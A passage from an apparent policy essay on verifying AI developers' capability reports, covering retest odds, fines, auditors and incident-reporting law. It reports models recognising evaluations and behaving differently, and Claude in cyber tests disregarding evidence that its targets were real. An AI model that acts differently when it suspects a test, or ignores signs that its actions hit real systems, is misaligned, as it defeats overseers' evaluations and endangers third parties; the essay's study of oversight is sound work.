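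The victim in this case held the evidence for almost twelve weeks but could not recognise it. Publishing a full set of scores for Haiku 4.5 instead of a bare "pass" wouldn't have helped the police, because the tip came from a task unrelated to any published score. Discovery depended on Anthropic's willingness to search its own logs, and it is unclear from the dates how much of the delay passed before anyone at the company knew.

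### Honest reports that are wrong

A regulator that finds an error in a report still has to work out whether the developer lied. Heron's developer might report a low score for hacking because it is hiding what the model can do, or because its engineers failed to draw out the model's full ability. Small choices in how the model is tested can change the score greatly. A model with a 10 per cent chance of succeeding at a task on each attempt has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A developer that allowed one attempt would report 10 per cent and a regulator that allowed ten would find 65 per cent, though both had calculated correctly.

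Test methods have also had to keep up with what models do. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that many earlier evaluations tested models like chatbots, by asking them questions as a user would. Such a test can miss abilities that appear only when a model has tools, time and several tries. Under the American threshold for cyber capability, a developer can benefit from this kind of error, because poor testing may keep its model off the government's list even if every number it reports is accurate.

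Models can also recognise a test and behave differently. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 in three kinds of invented scenario that tempted it to do something seriously wrong, and the model often said that it seemed to be in a test. According to the system card, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic withheld the full results for this reason and warned that they might not represent how the model would behave in a real emergency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown the same awareness. If Anthropic had reported only that the model passed, the statement would have been accurate, but readers wouldn't have learned that the company distrusted the test.

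A model that believes it is in a test can behave worse as well as better. In the four cases Anthropic found in its cyber tests, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the real internet. According to Anthropic, Claude tended to disregard or misread the evidence that its targets were real. A model's behaviour in a test may therefore be better or worse than its behaviour outside tests, so a developer can report test results honestly and still be wrong about how the model behaves elsewhere.

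Luck can also make an honest report differ from a retest, as with Heron's score of 83. Larger samples reduce that problem, but they can't show whether the developer faked its result or had a weaker red team. The regulator needs the developer's logs to determine that, because they record how many runs the developer made, how long its testers worked and which results it left out.

A fine for every inaccurate report gives developers a reason not to look for their own mistakes. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a developer has overlooked an incident, and that searching its logs would cost $1 million and reveal the incident for certain. If the regulator charges $30 million for every inaccurate report, even one that the developer corrects itself, searching costs $7 million on average. Not searching costs $6 million on average if outsiders are certain to find the incident, and less if they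 might miss it. The developer therefore saves money by not searching, however good outsiders are at detecting incidents.

If the regulator waives the fine when a developer finds and promptly corrects an honest error, the $1 million search is worthwhile when outsiders would find the incident more than 17 per cent of the time. The waiver can't replace other ways of catching false reports, because a developer that doesn't expect to be caught still has no reason to pay for the search. It also has to exclude deliberate lies, or developers about to be caught would describe their lies as oversights.

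### Ways to raise the odds

Random retests would help most against inflated scores, but they would not help against hidden incidents. If a regulator retests one model in four, and a retest exposes a particular kind of lie 80 per cent of the time, it catches 20 per cent of such lies. By the earlier formula, it would need a fine of $800 million to deter a developer from lying to get a pass worth $200 million. There are few enough frontier models that a well-funded regulator could retest all of them, which would reduce the necessary fine to $50 million. Randomising the questions and the date is more useful than randomising the choice of model, because a developer that doesn't know the questions or the date can't prepare the model for the retest. Gujarat's back-checks also had the advantage of surprise.

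A cleared auditor with access to a developer's full records could find discarded test runs as well as false numbers. The regulator would require the developer to open those records to the auditor, who would have a duty of confidentiality. The public would still see only a pass/fail verdict, which would preserve the incentive for candour that coarse results give developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for outside verification of this kind, based on deep and secure access to non-public information, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential.

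Anthropic has tried voluntary outside review. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) gave the company's assessment of its own models and was published with an independent review by METR. Anthropic redacted the public version of a later report, on Claude Mythos Preview, but promised to show some external reviewers the redacted passages and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's investigation of the cyber incidents goes further, since Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR all the time it needs, but an auditor with legal powers wouldn't have to rely on that intention.

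The public would also have to trust the auditor. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that evaluators not belong to AI companies, do other significant business with them or accept payment that depends on the findings. They also ask that evaluators have full editorial control and be open about their methods, findings and access. Such openness is hard to combine with a one-word public verdict. A compromise would be to publish what the auditor saw and how much time it had, but not the scores.

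*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous verification that should hold up even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The Decoder reports that the first level roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access, and that the fourth would be "treaty-grade". The paper appeared with the launch of AVERI, an institute for independent AI audits founded by Miles Brundage, formerly head of policy research at OpenAI.

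A register entry reading "Heron: pass, level 1" would show customers how thoroughly anyone had checked for a false report, though it would add nothing about Heron's score. Developers with nothing to hide would have a reason to ask for a higher level, and unravelling would put pressure on the others to follow. The label makes a false report more likely to be caught only if each level requires checks that somebody carries out.

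Delayed publication would let users and researchers help check a developer's report without exposing a new model to its competitors. In the earlier example of Heron's hidden disguise, honesty was cheaper than lying if the probability of detection was above 57 per cent with immediate publication, or above 25 per cent with secrecy. If the regulator published the finding after 18 months, when most customers had moved on to a newer model, the lost sales might fall from $30 million to $6 million, which would put the threshold at 35 per cent. Outsiders could help raise the probability of detection to that level only if the old model were still available to test, so the regulator would have to make the developer keep a copy. Discovery would also come after a dishonest developer had earned most of what the false pass was worth.

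Better protection for whistleblowers would complement re-tests, because employees know about things that re-tests miss. California could cover everyone who works on a model, including contractors, and let them take internal records to the authorities. A developer might respond by telling fewer people about bad results, but then engineers who weren't told about a flaw couldn't fix it.

The simplest change would be to widen the incident-reporting duty to cover losses of control during tests. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the current law, the 15-day deadline runs from the day a developer discovers an incident, so a developer can avoid triggering it by not searching its logs. A wider duty would have to include regular searches, and the regulator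 would have to check that the developer carried them out.
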